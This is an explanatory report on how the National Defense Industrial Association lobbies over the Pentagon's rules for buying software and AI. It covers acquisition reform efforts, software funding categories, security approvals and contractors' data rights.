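# The National Defense Industrial Association's advocacy on how the Pentagon buys software and AI

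## What NDIA is and how it tries to change purchasing rules

The National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) is a US trade association for companies that sell to the military. It traces its origins to 1919 and is based in Arlington, Virginia. Much of its policy work concerns the rules for buying equipment and services at the Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon; called the Department of War in many official documents since late 2025). In recent years that work has come to include software and artificial intelligence, which the Pentagon buys under rules that Congress and defense officials wrote mostly with ships, aircraft and vehicles in mind.

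In a comment letter to the Pentagon, NDIA (2026) counted over 1,600 corporate members and over 65,000 individual ones. In 2014 it had nearly 1,600 companies and 90,000 individuals, so corporate membership has barely changed while individual membership has fallen by more than a quarter. NDIA's president, David Norquist, was the Pentagon's comptroller (its chief financial officer) and later deputy secretary of defense. In *Strengthening America's Defense Industrial Base, Workforce, and Production Lines to Deter War*, Norquist (2025) told the House Armed Services Committee that most of the companies NDIA and its affiliates represent are small businesses. That is plausible, since roughly three-quarters of the whole defense industrial base counts as small under federal size standards, according to *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*. But the number of small members reveals little about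 their influence within NDIA. Its members also include firms with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, which do not always want the same rules as small businesses do. For example, an exemption for newcomers would help a start-up but not an established contractor.

NDIA discloses little about its funding. *Vital Signs 2024* (2024), its annual report on the state of the industry, describes the association as an educational nonprofit with 501(c)(3) tax status and "not a lobby firm". Federal tax law lets such organizations lobby as long as it is not a substantial part of their activity. General support to NDIA paid for the report, which had no direct sponsor. This leaves open how much of that support comes from the largest contractors.

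### From statute to contract

Purchasing rules usually start in Congress. Every year the House and Senate Armed Services Committees write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and most changes to buying law are in its Title VIII. The Congressional Research Service's *Acquisition Reform in the FY2016-FY2018 National Defense Authorization Acts (NDAAs)* (2018) counted 247 provisions in the acquisition titles of the three acts, an average of 82 a year, compared with 47 a year over the previous decade.

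The Pentagon then has to turn many of these provisions into contract language, chiefly in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), its addition to the government-wide Federal Acquisition Regulation. Officials publish a proposed rule, collect written comments and issue a final version. When they do not want to wait, they can issue a class deviation, which tells buyers to depart from the existing text across a whole class of contracts. Finally, the contracting officer, who has authority to sign the contract, puts the clauses into it and makes the judgment calls, such as whether a product counts as commercial.

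A reform can stall or change at any of these points. Congress expanded the Pentagon's rights to contractors' technical data in Section 815 of the fiscal 2012 NDAA, but almost three years later the Pentagon had still not proposed regulations to carry it out. Norquist attributes such failures to compliance pressures on program managers and contracting officers, which can conflict with what Congress intended.

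NDIA has a policy team of eight people, who support 28 divisions and 27 local chapters (Seeds, 2025, *NDIA Legislative Update*). The team tries to influence legislation through testimony, meetings, white papers and letters that go through a bill section by section. In its recommendations on the fiscal 2025 NDAA, for instance, NDIA backed three sections that would loosen the Truth in Negotiations Act, which requires contractors to provide certified cost data on some contracts. It also signs joint letters. In May 2020, NDIA and three other associations, writing as members of the Acquisition Reform Working Group, objected to several Pentagon legislative proposals, including one they said could weaken trade-secret protection. Joint letters are weaker evidence of what NDIA itself wants because the signers must all agree on the text.

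Once a law has passed, the Pentagon may publish a request for information before it drafts a rule, and trade associations can respond. They can later comment on the proposed rule, as NDIA did in its *Comments on the Proposed Rule for Assessing Contractor Implementation of Cybersecurity Requirements* (2024). NDIA tracks open regulatory cases week by week and can collect members' views through its working groups, which by mid-2025 included one on AI and one on intellectual property. It has fewer options once contracting officers apply the rules. It can file amicus briefs, which are arguments to a court from someone outside the case, but there is no comment period for a contracting officer's decision on a single contract.

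NDIA has long disliked the comment stage. In 2014 it argued that officials read the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law on outside advisory groups, so strictly that regulators and suppliers could only exchange formal letters when they needed to talk. It has a point about the quality of the rules, since people who have to follow a rule often spot defects that its drafters miss. But competitors, watchdogs and taxpayers can read the letters, which they can't do with a conversation.

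### The Vital Signs reports

NDIA relies on *Vital Signs* more than any of its other publications when it argues that the system needs changing. *Vital Signs* began as a pilot for an annual report on the health of the defense industry. Early editions summarized that health in a single score, which depends on the weights its makers choose. Edwards (2022), in *NDIA Releases Vital Signs 2022 Report on Defense Industrial Base's Health*, reported an "unsatisfactory" overall score of 69, which NDIA produced with the data firm Govini. Demand for defense goods scored 94 and competition 88.

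The 2025 edition instead combines a survey with 1,273 responses, public financial data and Pentagon contract data, and ends with 76 recommendations, 56 of them new. NDIA groups these under five headings and sorts them by how soon someone could act on them. The headings are budgets, digital modernization, foreign military sales, industrial readiness and supply chains. Intellectual property, cybersecurity and AI fall under digital modernization. Norquist put the report into the committee's record on February 26, 2025, the day NDIA released it.

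NDIA's web page *Vital Signs 2025 Report* (2025) describes the study's respondents as "industry and government leaders". The 2024 edition is more specific about its respondents, who were NDIA members and government employees polled over three weeks in the autumn of 2023. Of the 1,397 respondents, 568 worked for the government. Of the other 829, about half (418) came from small businesses, which NDIA defines as firms with up to $25 million in revenue or a small-business registration, and 193 came from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

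A poll like this is decent evidence of what bothers the people who answer it. It can't show how common a problem is across the industry, because the respondents weren't chosen at random. It also can't show what a given rule costs. The most awkward gap is the companies that looked at the Pentagon's terms and decided not to sell to it. They are unlikely to join a defense trade association, so they hardly appear in the data, yet their absence from the market is one of NDIA's main arguments for changing the terms. Another limitation is that the policy staff who draft NDIA's requests to Congress also wrote the 2024 report. For comparison, the research nonprofit MITRE hired an outside pollster, Atomik Research, for its *Breaking Barriers in Defense Acquisition* (2025), and the pollster screened all 1,004 respondents for familiarity with defense buying.

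The survey results are most persuasive where industry and government agree, because their interests differ. *Defense Industrial Base Continues to Face Headwinds, NDIA Report Says* (Heckmann, 2025) reported that 61 percent of private respondents and 63 percent of government respondents named the federal budget process among the industry's most pressing problems. Private respondents most often named complex and slow procurement, at 64 percent, but it was not among the government respondents' top three.

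Comparisons between years need more care. In *Vital Signs 2026*, Stewart (2026), NDIA's policy chief, wrote that private-sector concern about supply chains had dropped from 58 percent to 39 percent. Heckmann's 2025 figures were 54 percent for private respondents and 58 percent for government respondents, so Stewart may have used the government figure by mistake. Stewart also reported that worry about the burden and risk of compliance had risen from 23 percent to 50 percent in one year. Companies may have become more worried that quickly, but a different mix of respondents could produce the same increase.

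### The 2014 reform effort

NDIA's best-documented attempt to shape the whole purchasing system began in March 2014, when the House and Senate Armed Services Committees wrote to ask for ideas for the fiscal 2016 NDAA. Defense Daily's *NDIA Kicks Off Acquisition Reform Effort With a Focus on Accountability* describes the letter as a request for input from trade associations generally, and at least four other industry groups responded.

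NDIA chose Jon Etherton to lead the work. He had spent 14 years on the Senate committee's professional staff and had helped write most of the major purchasing laws of the 1990s. In *Reform of the Defense Acquisition System*, his April 30 testimony to that committee, Etherton (2014) estimated that opening the federal market to commercial products had saved at least tens of billions of dollars. But he acknowledged that reformers had wrongly assumed good judgment would replace the rules they removed. The Pentagon cut its acquisition workforce from 460,516 people to 230,556 over the 1990s, while Congress was asking that workforce to use more discretion. Agencies underfunded training, and auditors continued to grade people by compliance.

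Etherton argued more broadly that forces outside purchasing law, which he called boundary conditions, push the system back toward its old shape after each reform. These include personnel rules, the budget process, shareholders' demands, auditors and the press. NDIA's chairman, the retired Marine general Arnold Punaro, had earlier proposed scrapping the rulebook and starting again. Etherton preferred a more modest remedy, staggered expiry dates, so that Congress would have to review a few rules each year and renew any it wanted to keep.

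NDIA's *2014 Acquisition Reform Initiative* describes a kick-off meeting in May, an interim letter on July 10, and nine working groups that presented their proposals on July 29. NDIA then took the drafts to Pentagon acquisition officials and congressional staff, who added their own suggestions. On December 2, NDIA (2014) announced the result, *Pathway to Transformation*.

Much of the report is draft legislation that a committee could paste into a bill. On commercial buying, NDIA wanted contracting officers to presume that an earlier decision to treat an item as commercial still held, unless the head of the contracting office found it mistaken. It also wanted to separate the question of whether a product is commercial from whether its price is fair. These changes would reduce repeated paperwork for sellers. But commercial status can exempt a seller from supplying certified cost data, so the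 government would risk carrying one careless decision into later purchases until a senior official reversed it. Another proposal, more closely related to software, would have had congressional auditors study how well the Pentagon uses commercial approaches such as buying a capability "as a service" instead of owning it.

NDIA asked Congress to repeal two recent provisions on intellectual property, including Section 815, and to set up a government-industry panel on rights in technical data. Congress set up the panel. NDIA also wanted the law to require officials doing market research to contact knowledgeable people in industry or meet with potential bidders.

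NDIA also proposed a pilot in which each military service could pick up to four programs, each costing no more than $15 billion, and free their managers from most internal Pentagon regulation. Seven months earlier, Etherton had told the Senate that the streamlining pilots of the 1990s either produced no model worth copying or never ran. NDIA's answer was to choose smaller programs, which the bureaucracy would have less reason to resist. It also proposed a larger role for the uniformed service chiefs and supported this by quoting a 2012 Defense Business Board study that Etherton's testimony credits to Punaro. *Pathway to Transformation* acknowledges that some participants had led or served on earlier reform panels and names that study, but readers could still mistake the quotation for independent support.

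In its cover letter, NDIA admitted to leaving some known problems alone, partly because they "were not of interest to our members" and partly because they were boundary conditions. NDIA listed the budget process as one of these conditions and returned to it in a separate study in 2021.

When NDIA reissued the 2014 report that year, it said the original had set several reforms in motion but did not name them. The fiscal 2016 act did contain far more on procurement than other recent NDAAs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY2016 NDAA's Substantial Impact on Federal Procurement*. But the committees had asked several associations for ideas, and their own staff had contributed suggestions to NDIA's draft. A match between a recommendation and a later law is therefore weak evidence of NDIA's influence, since the idea may have started with the committee. The episode does show that NDIA had access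 to the committees. It sent feedback on a House reform bill in 2015, and in 2016 it sent the House committee's leaders a letter and legislative proposals on the next bill, according to NDIA's *2016 Acquisition Reform Initiative*.

### The Section 809 Panel

Section 809 of the fiscal 2016 NDAA also set up an independent expert panel. According to the Congressional Research Service, the panel had two years to recommend changes to laws and regulations that would streamline defense buying. It published an interim report in May 2017 and three final volumes between January 2018 and January 2019.

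The Section 809 Panel called its work on commercial buying Dynamic Marketplace. The Wisconsin Procurement Institute's *Zahn Update on Section 809 Panel* reproduces the core claim of the panel's first volume, that one-size-fits-all procedures keep the Pentagon away from a market that has outgrown the "captive industrial base of the Cold War era". The panel wanted the department to be able to buy from the entire market, with a focus on outcomes.

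The panel also proposed a bigger change, portfolio management. The Pentagon sets requirements for, funds and manages weapons program by program, and the panel wanted it to do all three for groups of related programs. That only works if a manager can move money from a program that is stuck to one that is ready, so the panel also asked for more freedom to shift funds after Congress has appropriated them. An article in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) still described the portfolio model that autumn as a proposal that would need congressional support. It listed limits on moving money between programs among the problems that a later commission on budget reform had left unsolved.

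Congress adopted all five of the Section 809 Panel's interim recommendations in the fiscal 2018 NDAA, according to *Section 809 Panel Releases Final Report to Congress*. A proposal on contractors' business systems, meaning their accounting, purchasing and similar controls, reached the Senate's fiscal 2021 bill, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed it in *U.S. Chamber Letter H.R. 6395, S. 4049, National Defense Authorization Act*. The panel's broader ideas met more resistance. The Pentagon's acquisition chief sent Congress a response to the final report in March 2019, and the Section 809 Panel (2019) answered the next month with clarifications on subjects including the Dynamic Marketplace and small business.

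There is little record of NDIA's own dealings with the panel. *Section 809 Panel's Work Is Far From Done*, an editor's column, mentions in passing that the commissioners interviewed NDIA along with many officials, companies and think tanks. Nine days after the panel's last volume came out, NDIA (2019) published its ten favorites among the volume's nearly sixty recommendations. The list shows support for those ten, but neither it nor the interview shows that NDIA backed the panel's program as a whole.

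NDIA clearly opposed one of the panel's recommendations, which was to end mandatory small-business set-asides (contracts for which only small firms may compete) and instead give small bidders a 5 percent price preference. *NDIA opposes Section 809 panel recommendation on small business set-asides* reports that NDIA argued in a white paper that set-asides bring new companies into the federal market. NDIA usually asks for fewer special purchasing rules, but here it defended one that benefits small businesses, which make up the majority of its member companies.

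## How software is bought, funded and approved for use

A military software project needs a purchase route, funding and security approval. The program office first chooses the route, which determines the reviews and paperwork the project will face. The project then needs unexpired money that Congress has appropriated for the right purpose. Finally, a security official has to approve the software before anyone can run it on a military network. Different people control each step, so a faster purchase may only lead to a longer wait for money or approval.

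### The purchase route

The Pentagon traditionally buys weapons by setting cost, schedule and performance targets early, then moving the program through a sequence of phases with a major review at each milestone. This makes some sense for a ship, because redesigning a hull halfway through construction is very expensive, but it is slow. Major weapon programs now take almost 12 years to deliver even an initial capability, according to *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reported that the average delivery time rose again the following year.

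This sequence suits software badly. Software has no real production phase, since copying a finished program costs almost nothing. Users often find out what they need only by trying an early version, and the code keeps changing for as long as anyone uses it. O'Hearn and Smith (2026), in *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness*, add that the old framework neither required regular contact with users nor measured whether the software was useful to them. A mistake in the requirements could therefore remain for years before anyone in the field saw it.

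Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meeting the Software Challenge* traces the Pentagon's new rules for buying software to problems with the F-35 fighter, which people in the program described as a computer wrapped in a jet. In the fiscal 2018 NDAA, Congress ordered a study of how the Pentagon buys software, and the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, concluded that the approach was broken. Congress then created the software acquisition pathway in the fiscal 2020 NDAA.

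The act set up separate tracks for applications and embedded software. An application, such as a planning tool, runs on commercial computers or in the cloud, and its developers can release a new version whenever it is ready. Embedded software runs inside a weapon or other military hardware, so developers also have to test it with equipment that may be scarce or unfinished. The Pentagon has since added a track for business systems.

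Programs on the pathway must show that their software works for operational use within a year of first committing development money. They must then update it at least once a year and automate their testing. In return, they are exempt from the rules for major programs, which otherwise apply above $300 million in research spending or $1.8 billion in total. The pathway also exempted them from the process for vetting requirements across the military services.

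NDIA has said little about the pathway. In July 2019 it hosted a discussion with Stacy Cummings, a senior Pentagon acquisition official, and summarized it in *DoD Rewrite of 5000 Series to Include a Software Acquisition Pathway* (2019). Most of the post describes the Pentagon's plans and the House and Senate bills. NDIA wrote approvingly that failures would be smaller and come sooner. It noted that people from industry had complained about the existing rules and suggested changes, but it did not list their suggestions or add its own. Five years later, in comments to the Pentagon on AI, NDIA (2024) complained that the acquisition process was too long for anyone to expect software quickly. It wanted the services to allow more flexibility in their acquisition strategies, but it did not mention the pathway, which was by then about four years old. NDIA clearly wanted faster software buying, but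 these documents are weak evidence that it pushed for the pathway.

On March 6, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make the Software Acquisition Pathway the preferred route for all software development, including software in weapons. He also made two contracting tools the default: commercial solutions openings, which are a simplified way to invite proposals, and other transaction agreements, which are contracts outside most of the standard purchasing rules.

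The order gives programs some flexibility. Under the official guidance in *Software Acquisition*, from DAU, the Pentagon's training university for buyers, programs still in planning should switch to the pathway or split, with custom hardware on a traditional route and software on the pathway. Programs already under way can continue but need a plan to move their software to the pathway at the next logical point. Acquisition executives should require a justification from any program that stays off the pathway.

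About 82 programs were using the pathway that month, according to *In the wake of Hegseth's software memo, experts eye further change* (Albon, 2025). Officials mostly blamed cultural inertia and fear of risk for the slow uptake. The pathway is still rare among the expensive weapon programs that GAO reviews each year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found three programs on it, up from none a year earlier, while 48 others used modern development methods on other routes. Two of the three switched when their five-year prototyping efforts ended, one of the points at which the guidance tells programs to move. George Lamb, a Pentagon software official, admitted in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Strives To Revolutionize Software Acquisition* that there had been no "huge successes" in persuading older programs to transfer.

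Joining the pathway doesn't guarantee a new way of working either. O'Hearn and Smith describe teams that paste their old, detailed requirements into the pathway's shorter template and lose the flexibility it was meant to provide. Staff reductions make this harder to fix, and 37 of the 48 programs that GAO assessed against leading practices reported them. Results were more positive in MITRE's *2026 State of Warfighting Acquisition Survey* (2026), where 79 percent of respondents rated the Pentagon moderately or extremely effective at fielding capabilities rapidly. But that question covered all defense buying and measured opinion, whereas GAO counted programs.

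Critics object that the Pentagon is removing safeguards along with the delays. A recently retired Air Force technology leader, speaking anonymously in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meeting the Software Challenge*, argued that industry likes the reform because it moves money quickly "with very few strings attached". The retired leader called speed a dangerous metric because it doesn't measure whether anyone uses the software or whether it works in combat. They also worried that companies with no record of delivery could win large contracts without competition and become the next complacent incumbents. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs an Air Force command-and-control portfolio, replied that contractors remain accountable for what they deliver. Defense officials added that the Pentagon's acquisition chief would have to approve flexible awards above $100 million.

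The objection about metrics seems right to me only in part, and GAO's work shows why. 

Speed is a poor measure of usefulness, but the older acquisition routes also carry risks. GAO has found that programs using those routes to develop software in quick cycles may struggle to oversee it, because the requirements process is still designed for a single finished product.

### The money

The Pentagon decides and spends its budget through Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE), a process that dates from 1961. In planning, officials turn national strategy into guidance about which forces and capabilities matter most. In programming, each military service proposes what to spend on its programs over the next five years. Budgeting turns the first of those years into a detailed request, which goes to Congress as part of the president's budget. Execution begins once Congress appropriates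 the money, which allows offices to sign contracts. A field unit may work on its part of the budget almost two years before the money arrives.

Congress gives each appropriation a purpose and a time limit. The purposes match the stages of a hardware program: research and development money pays for the prototype, procurement money for the production run, and operation and maintenance money for upkeep. An office generally has two years to make new commitments with research money, three years with procurement money, and one year with operating money.

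Take a small team that runs an app for scheduling aircraft repairs in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026:

| Task | Appropriation category | Last day to commit the money |
|---|---|---|
| Write a feature that predicts which parts will fail | Research and development | September 30, 2028 |
| Buy a $600,000 package of commercial licenses | Procurement | September 30, 2029 |
| Fix a bug | Operation and maintenance | September 30, 2027 |

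The licenses need procurement money because they cost more than $350,000, the threshold Congress set in its fiscal 2023 appropriations act for treating a purchase as an investment rather than an expense. If the licenses cost $100,000 less than the team expected but the bug takes longer to fix, the team can't spend the savings on the bug without a formal realignment of funds. That may need approval from Congress, and the team's operating money could expire in the meantime. If the fix also improves the app, someone has to decide how much of the work counts as an upgrade.

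The Air Force had much the same problem in 2023 with a patch for its accounting system. According to the Commission on PPBE Reform's *Final Report* (2024), financial managers and lawyers spent considerable time deciding which parts of the patch were upgrades and which were upkeep, a distinction that meant nothing to the developers. The program then had to realign its funds, which delayed the work. Using the wrong funds can also break the law. The commission counted 13 reported violations between fiscal 2011 and 2022 in which offices wrongly used operating money for software or related systems.

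Congress had created the commission in the fiscal 2022 NDAA. Its members proposed letting programs use research, procurement or operating money for the whole cycle of developing, buying, fixing and sustaining software. The repair-scheduling team could then pay for all three tasks from one category. The commissioners thought the Pentagon's existing pilot of a dedicated software category had shown the value of fewer barriers, but they worried that expanding it would add another category and create a new barrier between software and hardware.

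Under their proposal, a team that relied on operating money would still lose whatever it had not committed by September 30. To address that, the commission separately recommended letting the Pentagon carry 5 percent of its operating funds into a second year.

The obvious drawback of broader budget categories is that officials would make some choices during the year that Congress now makes. Norquist, who was one of the 14 commissioners as well as NDIA's president, argued in the Commission on PPBE Reform's *Interim Report Rollout Event* (2023) that appropriators would give up nothing, because they write a new bill every year and can reverse any change they dislike. That is true of next year's money, but not of choices made within the current year. The commission proposed holding programs to the plans in their budget documents, which works only if those documents are clear enough for Congress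 to notice a departure.

By late 2026 the Pentagon had taken several steps toward the commission's reforms, but there was little sign of a general change in the law on software money. In the fiscal 2025 NDAA, Congress required a cross-functional team to oversee the recommendations. The Department of Defense's *DOD PPBE Reform Implementation Plan* covers 26 initiatives with goals for 2028. The Pentagon also asked for two-year operating money and "Software Funding Flexibility" in its fiscal 2026 budget request, according to the Department of Defense's *FY2026 PPBE Reform Activities*. It is unclear whether appropriators agreed, because the summary of congressional action in the Department of War's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform* lists only the laws that created the commission and the oversight team. In July 2025, MITRE's *Extending Software Intensive Acquisition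 Pathways* still urged Congress or the Pentagon to resolve how software is funded, either by using existing categories flexibly or by providing "colorless money" for software.

NDIA hosted the launch of the commission's interim report at its headquarters in August 2023. NDIA's president, Norquist, helped to present the report, but he spoke as a commissioner. The event therefore doesn't show that NDIA endorsed the commission's proposals or was responsible for them.

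The same caution applies to continuing resolutions, the stopgap laws that fund the government when Congress misses its budget deadline. They usually prohibit new programs, so a team that planned to start an app in October has to wait. Norquist told the audience he could talk for an hour about their drawbacks, but he also warned that if the Pentagon learns to cope with them too easily, Congress has less reason to pass budgets on time. The commission eventually recommended allowing some new programs to start under carefully defined conditions.

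In its 2024 comments, NDIA asked for a formal policy allowing the Pentagon to buy cloud services for several years at a time, modeled on one at the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. It also suggested paying upfront to lock in current prices for computing, as airlines do with fuel. A multi-year deal would give suppliers steadier income and protect the Pentagon if prices rose, but it would also hold the Pentagon to the old prices if they fell.

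### Security approval

Software needs an approval called an authority to operate before it can run on a military network. The program team works out how much harm a breach could do, selects security controls to match, puts them in place and collects evidence that they work. Assessors check the evidence. A senior official, called the authorizing official, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is, the official signs the approval, often with conditions or an end date.

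This can hold up software that the Pentagon has already bought. *SWIFT to Launch May 1*, by PilieroMazza, a law firm that advises contractors, cites a January 2025 Defense Innovation Board finding that manual reviews and heavy documentation slow the fielding of critical software. More than a decade of reform has not solved the problem, according to *Outpaced*, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which also attributes it to legal authorities, governance and competing incentives. Officials have reason to ask for another document because doing so risks only a delay, whereas they may have to answer for a breach if they approve flawed software.

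NDIA's 2024 comments focused on cloud services, which go through FedRAMP, a government-wide approval program. NDIA called FedRAMP a bottleneck for AI and a particular burden on small companies. It asked the Pentagon to reuse existing approval packages across the department, under the slogan "approve once, use many times". It also wanted automated checks and continuous monitoring, so that a supplier could update an AI system without paying experts to take it through approval again. Investors in start-ups also pressed for faster approvals. A coalition letter published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) praised the House for addressing them in its fiscal 2025 bill.

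Reuse is the easiest of NDIA's security requests to defend, because the government still examines the evidence once. But a service that is safe enough for training records may not be safe enough for targeting data, and a mistake in the first review would affect every office that relied on it.

In April 2025 the Pentagon announced the Software Fast Track initiative (SWFT), a broader attempt to speed up approvals, and gave itself 90 days to produce a framework and a plan. Officials asked industry for advice on tools, outside assessments, and automation and AI. NDIA responded on tools and on AI on May 20.

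NDIA's *Software Fast Track (SWFT) Tools RFI* (2025) asked the Pentagon for a detailed list of the metadata that suppliers should collect and the criteria for passing. Suppliers would gather and keep the data, and could then certify their own compliance or hire a third party to check it. They would keep sensitive information to themselves. NDIA also warned that no single tool could assess risk across a large company's many products.

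With a defined list of required evidence, suppliers could automate how they produce it instead of assembling a new package for each official, and the government could compare products more easily. Suppliers also have reasonable grounds to withhold some evidence, because a full set of test results can reveal trade secrets and weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as sensitive. Suppose a logistics tool contains 400 open-source components and researchers discover a serious flaw in one of them. If the Pentagon has the software bill of materials, which lists those components, it can search for the flaw itself. Otherwise it has to wait for the supplier to notice and report the problem. NDIA supported producing these lists and described ways to export security reports to customers, but it did not say which records suppliers should be free to withhold.

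NDIA proposed a similar division of labor in its 2025 submission on AI, *Software Fast Track (SWFT)*. An AI system on the supplier's side would check the software against the government's requirements. Another on the government's side would manage the compliance reports without seeing the sensitive data behind them. The government would set the rules and the level of rigor, and the supplier would send back results and fixes.

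Such a system could check reports far faster than a person, but it could not detect whether the supplier had scanned the wrong version of the code or switched off an inconvenient test. Self-attestation has the same weakness. A third-party assessor would help, although one whom the supplier chooses and pays has some reason to be lenient. A better arrangement would let the supplier keep most of its evidence while the government inspected a random sample and ran its own tests on the delivered software. NDIA's standard list would make inspections easier because inspectors would know which records should exist.

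NDIA warned that automation has limits. Some machine-learning methods produce many false positives, which people then have to investigate. NDIA also pointed out that the industry uses several incompatible systems for identifying software. If a supplier lists a component under one identifier and a vulnerability database uses another, an automated search can miss the match. Better models should reduce the false positives, but fixing the naming problem also requires suppliers and database operators to agree on standards.

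The government's own testing is too weak to make up for poor evidence from suppliers. GAO found that only four of 19 rapid prototyping and fielding programs had completed, or planned to complete, the recommended cybersecurity assessments before moving to another acquisition route. The program replacing the B-52 bomber's radar plans to run two important cybersecurity tests after production has begun, when flaws are harder to fix. Faster approval would be less risky if the Pentagon used some of the time it saved for tests like these.

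The Pentagon's acting chief information officer, Katie Arrington, published a summary of the industry responses in December 2025, according to *SWFT Industry Feedback Highlight Challenges, Opportunities in Pentagon's Software Security Initiative* (Collins, 2025). NDIA was one of the groups that had replied. Another contractors' association, the Professional Services Council, had answered all three requests (PSC, 2025).

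## Who may use and share a contractor's data and code

The products the Pentagon uses need repairs and software fixes. If the original contractor is slow or expensive, the Pentagon may want to do the work itself or hire a competitor. Whether it can do so depends on its data rights, which are its license to use, copy and share the contractor's software and technical data, such as drawings and repair manuals.

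### Rights under current law

For products made to military requirements, the license depends mainly on who paid for development. If the government paid for everything, it gets unlimited rights and can give the material to anyone for any purpose. If the contractor paid for everything, the government gets limited rights in technical data and restricted rights in software. Under limited rights, officials can use the data inside the government but generally cannot give it to another company. Restricted rights also limit how many computers can run the program.

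If the government and the contractor both paid to develop the data or code, the government gets government purpose rights. It can then share the data or code with other companies for government work, including competitive bidding, but those companies can't use it commercially. The government and the contractor can also negotiate a different license.

These rules apply part by part, so one product can carry several licenses. A Pentagon handbook called the result "Swiss cheese" data rights, according to the Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon’s “Right to Repair” Crusade*.

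Some technical data is exempt from the who-paid rule. The Government-Industry Advisory Panel on Technical Data Rights' *2018 Report* reproduces the law's exceptions. A contractor can't restrict data about a part's form, fit or function, or data needed for operation, maintenance, installation or training. But the maintenance exception leaves out "detailed manufacturing or process data", which is roughly what another factory would need to build the part. The government can also share restricted data with outsiders for emergency repairs. These exceptions don't give the government the source code it would need to fix a bug, because the law does not count software as technical data.

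A license is also useless without the material it covers. The Government-Industry Advisory Panel on Technical Data Rights warned that some people confuse having a license with having the material, and that the Pentagon often fails to explain early enough what it will need for upgrades and upkeep. NDIA's web page *Intellectual Property* describes the same difficulty. The government does best if it negotiates early in a program, when it knows least about which data it will need.

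For commercial software, however, the Pentagon normally accepts the license other customers get, unless the terms conflict with federal law or don't meet its needs. The law also presumes that a company developed its commercial products at its own expense.

Suppose a company sells the Army a navigation unit for drones that has no commercial customers. The company spent $20 million of its own money on the core software. It then split the $4 million cost of an anti-jamming module with the Army. The contract requires the company to deliver the source code for both, a repair manual, and manufacturing drawings for a circuit board that it also developed at its own expense. The fiscal 2027 defense bills would change the Army's rights as follows:

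| Item | Who paid | Current law | Fiscal 2027 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core software | Company | Restricted rights | Government purpose rights, unless the company proves that it paid |
| Anti-jamming module | Both | Government purpose rights | Government purpose rights |
| Repair manual | Company | Unlimited rights | Probably no change |
| Manufacturing drawings | Company | Limited rights | Government purpose rights, as industry reads the bills |

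Today the Army can give the module's code to a rival company and pay it to add a feature. If the feature also requires changing the core, the Army has to go back to the original company or buy a broader license. Under the proposals, the Army could hand over the core too, unless the original company had proved that it paid for the core.

The House proposal sets a high standard of proof. *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (Goodlander, 2026), whose text matches later descriptions of the House provision, would require "clear and convincing evidence" and records of private funding. A company with good project accounts could meet that standard and keep its restrictions, but a start-up that wrote its core software before it kept such accounts might fail, even if it never took public money.

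### The data assertion list

A contractor that wants to restrict the government's use of its data or software has to identify the material on a data assertion list submitted with its proposal. In March 2026 comments to the Pentagon, NDIA explained that a contractor can't deliver unlisted material with a valid restrictive marking, even if the rules would otherwise allow one. If the navigation company forgot to list its core, it would have to deliver the code unmarked, and Army officials who opened the files years later would see no reason not to share them. Contractors can add items after the award, but they have to use different forms.

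NDIA complained that nobody agrees on how precise the list should be. Its members reported that officials were asking for more and more detail and were reluctant to add the lists to contracts. NDIA asked the Pentagon to put clear instructions in the forms but did not propose a standard of its own. Setting one is hard because an entry such as "navigation software" is quick to write but gives the Army very little idea which files it can share, while listing every file might take thousands of lines.

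NDIA's other two requests were more concrete. The Pentagon uses four forms, one for proposals and three for items that contractors identify later. NDIA asked the Pentagon to merge them into one form for use before the award and one for use after it, as the 2018 panel had suggested. NDIA also asked for an electronic system to replace a largely paper process that had barely changed since 1995 and in which lists could get lost.

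These are among NDIA's least controversial requests, because the government also needs to know what it has bought. The Lexington Institute, which opposes right-to-repair legislation, points out that the Pentagon has no central electronic store for contractors' data. It also cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which found that several services have bought the same intellectual property without realizing it.

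The 2018 panel, which NDIA had proposed in 2014, included members from government and industry. It wanted to keep the who-paid rule but couldn't agree on independent research and development, which is research that a company chooses for itself. Companies can recover some of the cost through the overhead they charge on government contracts, yet the spending counts as private when they work out data rights with the government. Taxpayers may therefore have contributed to technology that a contractor describes as privately funded.

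### The fiscal 2026 repair dispute

In 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Tim Sheehy, a Republican, wrote a military "right to repair" provision for the Senate bill. With some exceptions, it would have barred the Pentagon from signing a contract unless the company agreed to supply the data needed to operate and sustain the equipment, according to Roll Call's *Defense contractors fight back against NDAA repair language*. Warren and the trade associations that opposed her called the provision Section 836, while ITIF's *Defense Right to Repair Proposals Shouldn't Compromise IP, Innovation, or Safety* (2025) numbered it 835. The House had its own repair provision, Section 863.

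On September 16, 2025, NDIA joined more than 50 other associations in asking the Armed Services Committees to strike both provisions. The associations argued that under existing law the Pentagon was already supposed to negotiate for the data it needed, and that a blanket mandate would make it pay for data it didn't need. They also objected to the House version's price ceilings, some of which the Pentagon could change after signing a contract.

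A week later, Michael Seeds of NDIA's policy team argued in the association's magazine, *National Defense*, that the proposals would deter companies from working with the Pentagon and "hamper innovation" (quoted in Warren 2025). Seeds thought the Pentagon would get more access to intellectual property by being "a fair, collaborative partner with industry". ITIF, a technology policy think tank, called the legislation "a solution in search of a problem".

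Roll Call reported that contractor groups preferred a separate House provision on data-as-a-service, under which the Pentagon would pay for access to a contractor's data, for instance through an electronic connection, instead of buying a copy to keep. The Pentagon could avoid paying for drawings it never uses, and the contractor could keep a single version up to date. But Roll Call quoted no NDIA statement on the provision, so the report is only weak evidence of the association's position.

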